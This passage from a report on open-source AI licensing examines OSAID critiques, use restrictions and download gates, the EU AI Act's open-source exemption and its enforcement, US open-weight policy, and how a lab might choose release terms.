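Other critics find OSAID too strict. They argue that training code can't be essential for modifying a model, since people have made thousands of Llama derivatives without Meta's. This objection exposes a weakness in the Initiative's argument, because if practitioners mostly modify a model by training it further and don't need the original data for that, they don't need a description of the data either.

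The Initiative's best reply is that some changes need more than the weights. To remove private records from the training set, for example, a developer has to know what was in it and train again. That is a sound reason for requiring data information, but an even better one for requiring the data. RedMonk objects that at most two or three organisations could rebuild a large model even with all its data. This is true of the largest models, but people can learn a lot from data without retraining. An author could search it for a book, and a researcher could check whether it contained the questions in a test. A description of the data seldom allows such checks.

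The strict critics are right that a description is a poor substitute for data the developer could publish, but the Initiative is also right that some developers can't publish theirs. The G7 text handles this better than OSAID because it requires the data by default and accepts a description only for the part that nobody can share.

It is harder to judge how much relying on public data hurts a model's performance. Apertus's developers trained it only on publicly available data, removed personal information and respected websites' opt-outs, even retroactively. One participant in the Initiative's forum thread *Apertus* thought its performance "isn't really there yet". But public institutions have smaller budgets than the leading companies, so the gap may be due more to funding than to the data.

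### Should anyone apply "open source" to AI?

RedMonk would drop the term "open source" for AI. It compares software to apples and AI to an apple pie, because source code is only one ingredient of a model and often not the most important. It also thinks any workable definition will need so much explanation that critics with a simpler message will win the argument. Some critics found the resulting definition confusing, and one quoted in The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024) objected to how it combines training data with open-source software.

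When some software companies wanted licences that protected their business, the open-source community told them to find a name other than "open source", and they settled on "Fair Source". RedMonk argues that AI developers could do the same, and it now expects "open weights" to become the usual term through the G7 labels. Companies would then have a respectable word for what they actually release, and "open source" would keep its meaning in software.

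If the term "open source" were dropped for AI, developers of models such as OLMo, who release much more than weights, would lose the word that distinguishes them. European law also uses the term for AI, so someone would still have to decide what it covers.

Meta kept calling Llama open source, and Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, accused it of "bullying" the industry over the term. Asay writes in *The future of open source will be messy* that Meta and other developers won't let the Initiative police the term, and that programmers don't seem to care. Asay has a point about programmers, since Hugging Face greeted Meta as "the OGs of open source LLMs" (the pioneers) when Muse Glimmer came out.

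Llama's licence plainly broke the open source rules against excluding groups of users or fields of use, which were already more than twenty years old. Meta's best defence for calling Llama open source is that almost any small company can download it, change it and sell a product built on it, which is what most people want from open source. There was also no agreed definition of open source AI until October 2024, but the unsettled question was what counts as a model's source code. Meta could have accurately called Llama "open weights", as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.

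### Are use restrictions compatible with openness?

Supporters of responsible AI licences accept that these licences do not meet the Open Source Definition, but still regard the models released under them as open, since anyone may change and sell the models. An earlier scheme that graded openness on a scale classed BLOOM as open, while White and colleagues call the model "source-available". RedMonk, which is strict about the term "open source", says that OpenRAIL licences share many of the values of permissive ones "in spirit".

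The Initiative's own notes partly back these supporters. They explain that criterion 6 is mainly meant to stop licence traps that keep businesses out, and a ban on harassment does not keep businesses out. But the criterion's wording is broader and covers any specific field of use, including the medical advice that OpenRAIL bans.

The Open Source Initiative regards responsible development as a separate matter, partly one for government regulation, and doesn't oppose safety measures. Its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) allows developers to publish warnings or safety tests, but not to make good behaviour a condition of the licence.

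Supporters of OpenRAIL have a fair case for calling its models "open", since a model under an OpenRAIL licence is far more open than one available only through a paid service. "Open source" has a more exact meaning. If the Open Source Initiative has approved a licence, a user knows before reading it that it doesn't prohibit any use or exclude any group. If the Initiative allowed even one well-meant exception, users would have to check every licence for others.

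### Does a gate make a release less open?

A gate isn't part of the licence, so it needs a separate test. The closest rule in the OSD is criterion 10, which requires a licence to be technology-neutral. Its text doesn't mention clicking, but according to the annotation, which isn't formally part of the definition, the criterion is aimed at licences that require "an explicit gesture of assent".

In 2002, somebody asked the Open Source Initiative to approve a licence that required every user to click to accept its terms. In an appeal for opinions on Slashdot, the Initiative reported that the people it had consulted thought a licence without a click gave weaker legal protection. According to Gasperson, in *Open Source definition could change to include "click-wrap" terms*, board member Russell Nelson predicted that even free software would soon need users' explicit assent. Behlendorf (2002),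 in *Legal soundness comes to open source distribution*, objected that someone who installed the Debian operating system from a CD and opened a browser might first have to click through "ten dozen" boxes of legal text.

Criterion 10 of the Open Source Definition (OSD) rules out a licence that grants rights only to people who click to accept it. Such a licence would stop people from passing on weights by torrent or memory stick, or building them into a camera with no screen. It would also block automated downloads, since a build server can't click to accept. The Llama 4 licence avoids this problem because people can also accept it by using the files, but it fails other OSD criteria.

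A gate in front of an Apache-licensed model works differently, because the licence doesn't require users to go through it. Apertus's gate requires users to accept a use policy and collects their name, country, affiliation and internet address, according to Tutorial of Life (2026). Suppose Anna accepts the policy, downloads Apertus and puts a copy on her own server. Ben then downloads her copy without accepting the policy. He still has every right that Apache 2.0 grants, as criterion 7 requires. If the licence required users to accept the policy, Ben would have no rights until he did so, and Anna couldn't offer the files on a server without a gate. The licence on Apertus therefore meets the OSD despite the gate.

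OSAID is harder to satisfy, because the developer must release the system "under terms and in a way that" grants the freedoms, which covers the method of release as well as the licence. A participant in the Apertus thread pointed out that the use policy contains obligations that Apache 2.0 doesn't. Anna has promised not to use the model for certain purposes, so unlike Ben, she isn't free to use it for any purpose. On a strict reading, the developers' own page fails OSAID and Anna's copy passes. On a lenient reading, the licence gives both of them the freedoms, and Anna has made a separate promise that she could have avoided by finding another copy. The strict reading fits the wording better, since most people will go to the official page.

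A gate's requirements matter more than its existence. A form that records an email address and automatically approves everyone does not restrict use, so it seems to remove no freedom. Manual approval conflicts more clearly with OSAID, which requires that people be able to use the system "without having to ask for permission". Mozilla's table gives gated items the same mark as partial ones.

The Open Source Definition (OSD) is more tolerant of a publisher who turns people away, because criterion 5 restricts the licence's terms, and open-source developers have never had to give a copy to everyone who asks. But criterion 2 requires a well-publicised way to get the source code, so a release would be hard to defend as open if its publisher rejected most applicants and no other copy was in circulation. Once an Apache-licensed model is in circulation, a rejected applicant can lawfully get it from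 anyone who has it.

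## When European law treats a release as open source

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, exempts developers from some duties if they release a model under "a free and open-source licence". Its test for such a release is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definitions in some ways and stricter in others.

### What the exemption covers

The duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations. Meta's SAM 3.1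 is probably outside these rules because it outlines objects in pictures and doesn't generate language, images or video. Giving a model away doesn't put it outside the rules, because a free release can still be commercial.

The Act calls the developer a "provider". The first four duties below come from the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the current text. The last comes from Article 54.

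| Duty | Open-source release |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their systems | Exempt |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Still applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Still applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Exempt |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that releases a model under an open licence still has to explain what data it used and how it complied with copyright law. According to Recital 104, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, this is because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal either.

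The exemption spares a developer less work than it seems to, because qualifying requires publishing information on the model's architecture and use. The developer mainly avoids having to keep records of training, testing and energy use that the authorities could otherwise request, and to pay for a representative, which matters most to a small foreign company. The exemption doesn't help a business that builds a product on the model, because the business gets only the public documentation and keeps its own duties under the Act.

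Models with "systemic risk" get no exemption. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the Commission estimates the training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵, and an Apache licence would no longer exempt the model. A distilled model's total excludes the computation used to train its teacher, which helps small models such as Muse Glimmer stay under the threshold.

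Most people who fine-tune a model don't take on these duties. The Commission treats someone who fine-tunes a model as the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning used more than about a third of the computation that trained the original. Even then, their duties cover only the changes.

### The Commission's test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act's open-source exemption. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission decides whom to investigate and fine, so a developer who ignores the guidelines should expect to defend its view in court.

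The licence must give everyone four rights.

- *Access* means that anyone interested can get the model without payment or other restrictions.
- *Use* means that the developer won't charge for use or restrict it through its intellectual property. Terms that require credit, or distribution on the same or comparable terms, are acceptable.
- *Modification* means that anyone may change the model freely.
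- *Distribution* means that anyone may pass on the model or a changed version, subject to limited conditions such as keeping the copyright notice.

The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: limits to non-commercial or research use, bans on distribution, restrictions that start at a certain number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses. These rule out many of the community licences described earlier. MiniMax M2.7 fails because its licence is non-commercial, and Kimi K3 fails because large hosting companies need a separate agreement. Kimi K2 is harder to classify because its extra term applies only above a user or revenue threshold. That term requires a credit line rather than another licence, and the Commission accepts credit requirements, so K2's licence probably passes. The model's size may bring it under the systemic-risk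 rules anyway.

The guidelines also make an exception for safety. A licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but specific terms may restrict uses posing "a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights". The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly single out particular users. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, lists this exception in the final version. The Open Source Definition has no such exception. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines' own rule on use, which allows only terms on credit and onward distribution. Article 53 doesn't mention safety restrictions, so the Court could take a stricter view than the Commission.

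The developer must not charge for the model in other ways either. The Commission counts these as payment:

- a dual licence that is free for academics but costs money for businesses or above a certain scale;
- paid support without which the model doesn't work, or which users have to buy to get access;
- hosting the model only on the developer's own site, where users must pay or see paid advertisements.

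A release can still count as open source if the developer sells optional support or a premium version with more features, as long as the open model stays free and usable. Under Recital 103 of the EU AI Act, putting a model in an open repository does not in itself count as charging for it.

Finally, the developer must publish the weights and enough information about the architecture and use for others to work with them. At a minimum, this covers the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limits, and what people need to build it into a system. Chae and colleagues think a model card can often provide this information. But uploading a model to the Hub is not enough to qualify, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) points out. The study suggests that some publishers wrongly rely on the exemption, and cites earlier research in which fewer than half of the models had a card.

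None of this requires releasing training data or training code, so Muse Glimmer, which almost certainly fails OSAID for lack of both, could still qualify for the exemption. The French consultancy inno3's *Open Source and AI* criticises the Act's definition as minimalist because it doesn't ensure that anyone can see the data or reproduce the model.

### Whether a gated model can qualify

The guidelines allow a developer to verify users before giving them access, as a reasonable safety or security measure, if the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But they treat a developer that requires personal data in return for access as if it charged money. The only exception is for data used strictly for the security of the model, with no commercial gain.

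Every gate on the Hub gives the publisher at least a username and an email address, so the second paragraph could apply to all of them. But it can't rule them all out, because the first paragraph allows developers to verify users, which requires handling personal data. The sensible way to reconcile the two is to look at what the developer does with the data. A developer should keep the exemption if it checks applicants to keep a dangerous model from criminals and then deletes the records, but lose it if it uses the list to advertise its paid products.

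Many download gates are hard to classify. Suppose a developer collects email addresses only to tell users about corrected versions. Under the Commission's guidelines, this is allowed if a correction repairs a security flaw, but apparently not if it fixes a compatibility problem. Recital 103 of the AI Act, however, accepts data use for "security, compatibility or interoperability". The developer would have the better argument, because the recital is part of the Act and the guidelines are only the Commission's reading of it.

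A gate that rejects applicants is riskier. Refusing everyone from a country when no law requires it looks like the discrimination the Commission had in mind, but a refusal that sanctions law requires is hard to call unfair. A developer who gives no reasons would struggle to show that its refusals were legally required.

It is uncertain whether Apertus qualifies for the exemption, because its gate records a promise about use, which isn't obviously a security measure. But its developers don't need to depend on the exemption entirely. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they have published a training summary on the Commission's template and a document on transparency and copyright under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. They don't claim that these documents satisfy the law. Other developers with good reasons for a gate could take the same precaution.

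### Four releases under the test

The outcomes below assume that each model is general-purpose and has no systemic risk.

| Release | Outcome | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, no gate | Qualifies if the architecture and usage information is public | Clear |
| Apache 2.0 behind a gate | Qualifies if the gate treats applicants fairly and uses their data only for security | A reading of two paragraphs |
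| Responsible AI licence (RAIL) | A short list of narrow bans could qualify; the common OpenRAIL lists probably don't | A reading |
| Llama 4 Community License | Doesn't qualify | Clear |

An Apache licence gives all four rights, so for an ungated Apache model only the documentation is left to check. A release with an empty model card could fail to qualify as open source for that reason alone.

Whether a RAIL qualifies as open source depends on its list of bans. The Commission accepts requirements to distribute on comparable terms, so the licence can require later recipients to accept the same bans. But each ban has to meet the safety exception, and a single ban that fails presumably disqualifies the licence. A ban on using a model to harm children would pass easily. The ban on disparaging people in Stable Diffusion 2's licence would be hard to justify as protection against a significant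 risk, and OpenRAIL's blanket ban on medical advice looks disproportionate, though a more lenient regulator might reply that health is an interest the exception protects. A developer who wants both use restrictions and the exemption should cut the list to a few serious harms and define each one.

Llama 4's licence sets a user threshold, which the Commission gives as an example of a restriction that disqualifies a release from being open source. It also excludes licensees based in the EU, although an open-source release must be accessible to anyone interested. Meta therefore can't rely on calling Llama open source, at least under European law. The consequences aren't immediate, because Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line.

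### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that wrongly assumed it was exempt now risks these fines.

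The EU amended the Act the same summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not change the August enforcement date, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The open-source exemption is unchanged in the consolidated text of Article 53.

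The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, takes the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have their documents ready. By late November, the enforcement work described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still consisted of questions, mostly to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission had not announced a decision on whether any particular licence qualifies as open source.

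A first decision could come from a complaint. The AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on a model and believe its developer has broken the rules. If a developer refuses to supply documentation because it considers its licence open source, a company building on the model can ask the Office to look into it. The risk of a fine could also last up to ten years. Under draft procedural rules reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, within that ten-year maximum.

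### The American debate in 2026

In the United States, the debate in summer 2026 was over whether to restrict open-weight models at all. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions", arguing that they would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese models (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

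The measures that followed were mostly about country of origin. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that a bill that had advanced by early September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Some also feared that the government would put Chinese developers on the Entity List over claims that they had distilled American models on a large scale. It had not done so by mid-October, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a policy of procurement bans and support for American models instead of a general ban.

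Part of the worry about open-weight models was their capability. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate from July that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. California's law on frontier AI uses a size threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Chae and colleagues find that it leaves out most open-weight models. Controls on weights that are already public would have limited effect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right points.

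These measures apply regardless of a model's licence. A procurement ban on Chinese models would cover both a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 and Kimi K3 under its own terms, but not Muse Glimmer. A company that sells to American government agencies therefore needs to know who developed its model and the base model, as well as what the licence allows.

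## Choosing terms for a release

A developer that publishes weights can loosen its terms later but can't tighten them for people who already have the files under Apache 2.0, because that permission is irrevocable. The terms on the first upload therefore deserve the most thought. They depend on the developer's goals for the release, which usually call for different terms.

### Which instrument serves which aim

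| Aim | Instrument | Cost in adoption | Legal review by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Permissive licence, no gate | None | Minutes, if the company already accepts that licence |
| Income from companies that sell access | Revenue threshold for hosts | Some hosts stay away | Short for most users, a negotiation for large hosts |
| Income from every business | Non-commercial terms with a paid licence | High | Every business has to ask first |
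| Keeping out large rivals | User threshold | Low | A user count for the whole group |
| Limiting misuse | RAIL, or a use policy inside the licence | Highest in medicine, law and utilities | Each ban checked against each product |
| Legal protection | Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW, and cleared training data | Low | Low |
| Knowing who the users are | Automatic gate | Low to moderate | A form, and tokens for build servers |
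| Choosing the users | Manual gate | High | A wait, and perhaps a refusal |

Developers easily overlook the work of reviewing a licence because their users do it. *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) collected 1,479 distinct licence texts from model cards on Hugging Face, on top of 747 standard licences. A company's lawyers can approve Apache 2.0 once and then accept every model released under it, whereas they must read a custom licence afresh for each developer and often for each version. If 2,000 companies each spend five hours on a new licence, the total is 10,000 hours, more than five years of work for one lawyer. Some companies will choose another model instead of reading the licence.

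A developer can still earn money from a model released under a permissive licence, but not by charging for permission to use the weights. *Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development* (2026) followed software firms before and after they began to develop open-source products, and found that their profitability rose steadily afterwards. This is encouraging for a developer that also sells hosting or support, but it is weaker evidence for a laboratory, which has to pay for an expensive training run before it has anything to release.

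Charging the companies that sell access to the model is more direct. According to a court filing, Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with companies that host Llama (Adebayo, 2025, *Meta agreed to share revenue with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals*). Llama's public licence is free, so Meta must have made these agreements separately. Large hosts are practical to charge because they are few, easy to find and anxious to avoid a dispute with a developer whose next model they will want.

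A user threshold is a poor way to keep out rivals. The few companies above 700 million users can usually train their own models, and a fast-growing start-up, which may be the more dangerous competitor, is below the limit. The clause also prevents the developer from calling its release open source under the Open Source Definition and from claiming the European exemption.

Developers who want to limit misuse have mostly turned to responsible AI licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found these on 12.1 per cent of models and open-source licences on 61.5 per cent, which must be shares of the models that have a licence at all. It also describes a generator that lets developers build a licence by choosing from 25 ready-made clauses. This meets a real demand for customised bans, and the standard wording saves lawyers from interpreting a new phrase each time, although they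 still need to review each different selection of clauses separately.

For legal protection, the training data matters more than the licence, since no licence can stop an outsider from suing over the data. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes two models that one researcher fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B, an Apache-licensed base. The researcher trained the first on a full collection of medical articles, some with non-commercial terms, and kept it private because the law on releasing such weights is unsettled. The researcher trained the public model only on articles whose licences allowed commercial use and adaptation.

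### The move towards permissive licences

DeepSeek replaced its own licence, which included a list of banned uses, with MIT when it released R1 in January 2025. It explained in its Chinese release note that a non-standard licence had made the terms harder for developers to understand.

OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In the model cards, it advertises their Apache 2.0 licence as free of patent risk and copyleft (share-alike terms). Competition probably influenced OpenAI as well. Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source.

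Google switched in spring 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and gave up the power to restrict usage that it had reserved in its earlier terms. The most likely motive is again competition, this time with Alibaba, whose Qwen models of similar size mostly had the same licence already. When Hugging Face presented Meta's Muse Glimmer, it compared the model with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B. A developer with a custom licence would stand out unfavourably among those three.

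Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break with Llama, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the Muse family would include open models. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, with no gate on downloads. In Saini (2026), *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Amanda Brock of the trade body OpenUK calls Muse Glimmer's terms "markedly different from Llama" because they contain no commercial restrictions.

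Zuckerberg gave his reasons in an essay published the same day. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes him as arguing that the United States and its allies should lead in open models, and that limiting access to such models would centralise AI. He also defends distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's licences for Llama 2 and 3 had forbidden distillation into other language models. Constellation Research adds a commercial explanation, that Meta earns its money from advertising and can give models away, which puts pressure on companies that sell them.

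### Stricter terms for larger models

Meta had also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them about nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Meta used a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms" instead of Apache 2.0, according to its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The announcement offers the weights on Hugging Face and three cloud platforms and mentions no access form, but downloads may still be gated.

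Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, sets out the licence's main conditions.

- Developers may adapt the model or ship it inside their own software without a fee.
- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue has passed 20 million dollars over 12 months.
- Products built on the model must show "Built with Muse Spark Open".
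- Military and critical infrastructure uses are banned.

The hosting rule in Muse Spark Open's licence closely resembles the one Moonshot AI put in Kimi K3's licence three months earlier, including the 20 million dollar figure. The rule weakens the idea that Meta doesn't need revenue from its models. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) connects the release with the European exemption for open-source models, but the hosting rule disqualifies the licence from that exemption.

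Several Chinese developers had moved the same way in 2026, including MiniMax with M2.7 and M3 and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. The direction of change therefore differs by developer, but model size explains much of the difference.

| Model | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 |
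| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | MIT |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Own licence, with a hosting rule |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Own licence, with a hosting rule |

Muse Glimmer runs on a single graphics processor, so many of its users don't need a host and a hosting rule would bring in little money. Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory, which Meta supplied in a demonstration with two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Most users will rent access from a host, and the developer can ask for a share of the host's income. NVIDIA has less reason to charge hosts because it sells them chips. DeepSeek's choice doesn't fit this explanation, and seven releases can't establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that developers offer the most generous terms where they give up the least revenue.

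Prices give a clue to how the hosting rule works. On 16 October, the day after the release, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging 1.25 dollars per million input tokens and 4.25 dollars per million output tokens. Meta charges the same for its own closed model, Muse Spark 1.3. If any host could sell the model without an agreement, one would normally undercut the others soon. The equal prices may come from the hosts' agreements with Meta, or they may only be launch prices that everyone copied.

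The most restrictive option is to let no outsider download the model. Meta keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed, and Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, cited security and performance as general reasons for such decisions. Yet Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, as TechCentral.ie points out. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless Meta thinks only other companies' secrecy is dangerous. Wang also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes it, so Meta should avoid a manual gate like the one that turned away Chinese applicants for SAM 3.1.

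### Whether permissive terms cause adoption

Developers who choose Apache 2.0 or MIT often expect the licence to attract more users. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) looked at the text-generation models with the most downloads and likes on Hugging Face over 30 days and found that most had permissive licences. It also found that the most downloaded models were usually small. Small models are cheaper to run, and their developers are more willing to license them freely, so permissive licences could be common among popular models even if they didn't increase use.

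Comparing downloads of models under different licences can be misleading. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under its own custom licence, and R1, which is the same size, a month later under MIT. Longpre and colleagues found that R1 accounted for 2.8 per cent of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025, and V3 for 1.0 per cent. But R1 was also a reasoning model that made headlines around the world, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of its extra downloads were due to the MIT licence.

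Restrictive terms have also not stopped some models from becoming very popular. After Stable Diffusion came out under an OpenRAIL licence, image generators of its type rose from under 1 per cent of the Hub's downloads to 20 per cent, according to Longpre and colleagues. Keller and Bonato found in *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* that OpenRAIL's share of licensed repositories grew from 0.5 to 7 per cent between September 2022 and January 2023. The most likely explanation is that people wanted the model and accepted its licence, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

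Inaccurate licence labels also distort the comparison. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced licences from parent models to their descendants and found a drift from restrictive terms towards permissive ones. When someone relabels a Llama fine-tune as Apache 2.0, its downloads count in favour of permissive licensing, although Meta's terms still apply. A licence might also appear to help on one measure of popularity and not on another. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), which covers 66,909 models, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was only 0.36.

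Traffic through hosted services is also limited evidence for choosing a licence. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. The companies he interviewed mainly wanted to save money. Customers of such a gateway never download the weights, so the licence affects them only indirectly, by determining which hosts can offer a model and at what price.

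A convincing test would compare the same weights under two licences. Suppose *D* is a model's downloads in a given week. A researcher could fit

log *D* = *m* + *w* + *cP*

where *m* is a constant for each model, *w* is a constant for each week, and *P* is 1 while the licence is permissive and 0 otherwise. The constant *m* absorbs the model's size and quality, which don't change when the licence does. The estimate of *c* then comes from models that switch. It would still need a correction for age, because downloads usually fall as newer models appear, and for the publicity that a change of licence attracts.

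*The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026) uses a related design for software, comparing projects in the year after they adopted their first licence and in the year after they adopted their last, while controlling for programming language, timing and the general popularity of the new licence. A project may still change its licence because its owners already expect it to grow. Few models allow a clean comparison. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi dropped a royalty from the licence of Falcon-40B and put the same weights under Apache 2.0, but it did so within about a week of launch, too soon to establish how the model would have fared under the old terms.

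No study of this kind separates the effect of a model's licence from the effects of its quality, size and price. Still, a permissive licence plausibly increases adoption among some users. A company with a strict list of approved licences can't use a model outside it, and a hosting provider that would have to negotiate terms may offer a rival model instead. Hobbyists probably care much less. A developer should therefore ask who its intended users are before giving up income for a permissive licence.

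### One laboratory, three sets of terms

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 120 billion parameters. It wants broad use, some income from large hosts and a record of early users, and it is considering three combinations of release terms.

| | Apache 2.0, automatic gate for eight weeks | Hosting rule, automatic gate for eight weeks | Non-commercial licence, manual gate |
|---|---|---|---|
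| Broad use | Best | Good, except through hosts that refuse to sign | Poor |
| Income from hosts | None by right | Yes, from those that sign | Yes, but each business must negotiate |
| Record of early users | Partial | Partial | Fuller, but of far fewer people |
| European open-source exemption | Possible, if the gate collects data only for security | No | No |

The third combination is a poor fit for the laboratory, which would have to review every applicant and negotiate with every small business when it only wants money from a handful of hosts.

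The choice between Apache 2.0 and a licence that requires large hosts to sign an agreement depends on how those hosts would respond. Suppose that under Apache 2.0 they would together sell 10 million dollars' worth of access a year. Under the stricter licence, hosts that make half of those sales agree to give the laboratory 10 per cent of their revenue from the model, and the others drop it. The laboratory earns 500,000 dollars a year and loses half of its reach through large hosts. Apache 2.0 is the better choice if that extra reach would bring in more than 500,000 dollars a year in other profit, such as from support contracts or custom training. Hosts are more likely to refuse if the laboratory is little known and has close competitors, since they can offer a similar model without signing anything.

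If the laboratory adopts the hosting rule, it should sign contracts with the main hosts before the release. Meta had seven platforms offering Muse Spark Open on the first day. Early access to the files and technical help give hosts a reason to sign, and a signed contract helps the laboratory avoid an argument over whether copyright protects weights. The rest of the licence should be as close to Apache 2.0 as possible, with no output ban or required product label, so that ordinary companies can review it quickly. The licence needs its own name, because "Modified Apache" would mislead people who search by licence.

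The hosting rule should also expire. Longpre and colleagues observe that a better or more efficient version of a model typically appears well within a year, so most of the hosting income will come early. The licence can state that the weights move to Apache 2.0 twelve months after release. Hosts can then plan around that date, and companies worried about depending on a small laboratory know they will eventually have permanent rights.

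The gate will not record early users who download from a mirror. The laboratory can improve the record by giving people who register access a week early and asking them to report bugs. It should ask only for the details it needs, probably an email address and an organisation, and keep its own dated copy of the list. According to Gillin, NVIDIA, which publishes competing models, paid nearly 13 billion dollars for Hugging Face in September 2026. A laboratory that considers the list of its early users commercially sensitive may therefore prefer to take registrations on its own site.
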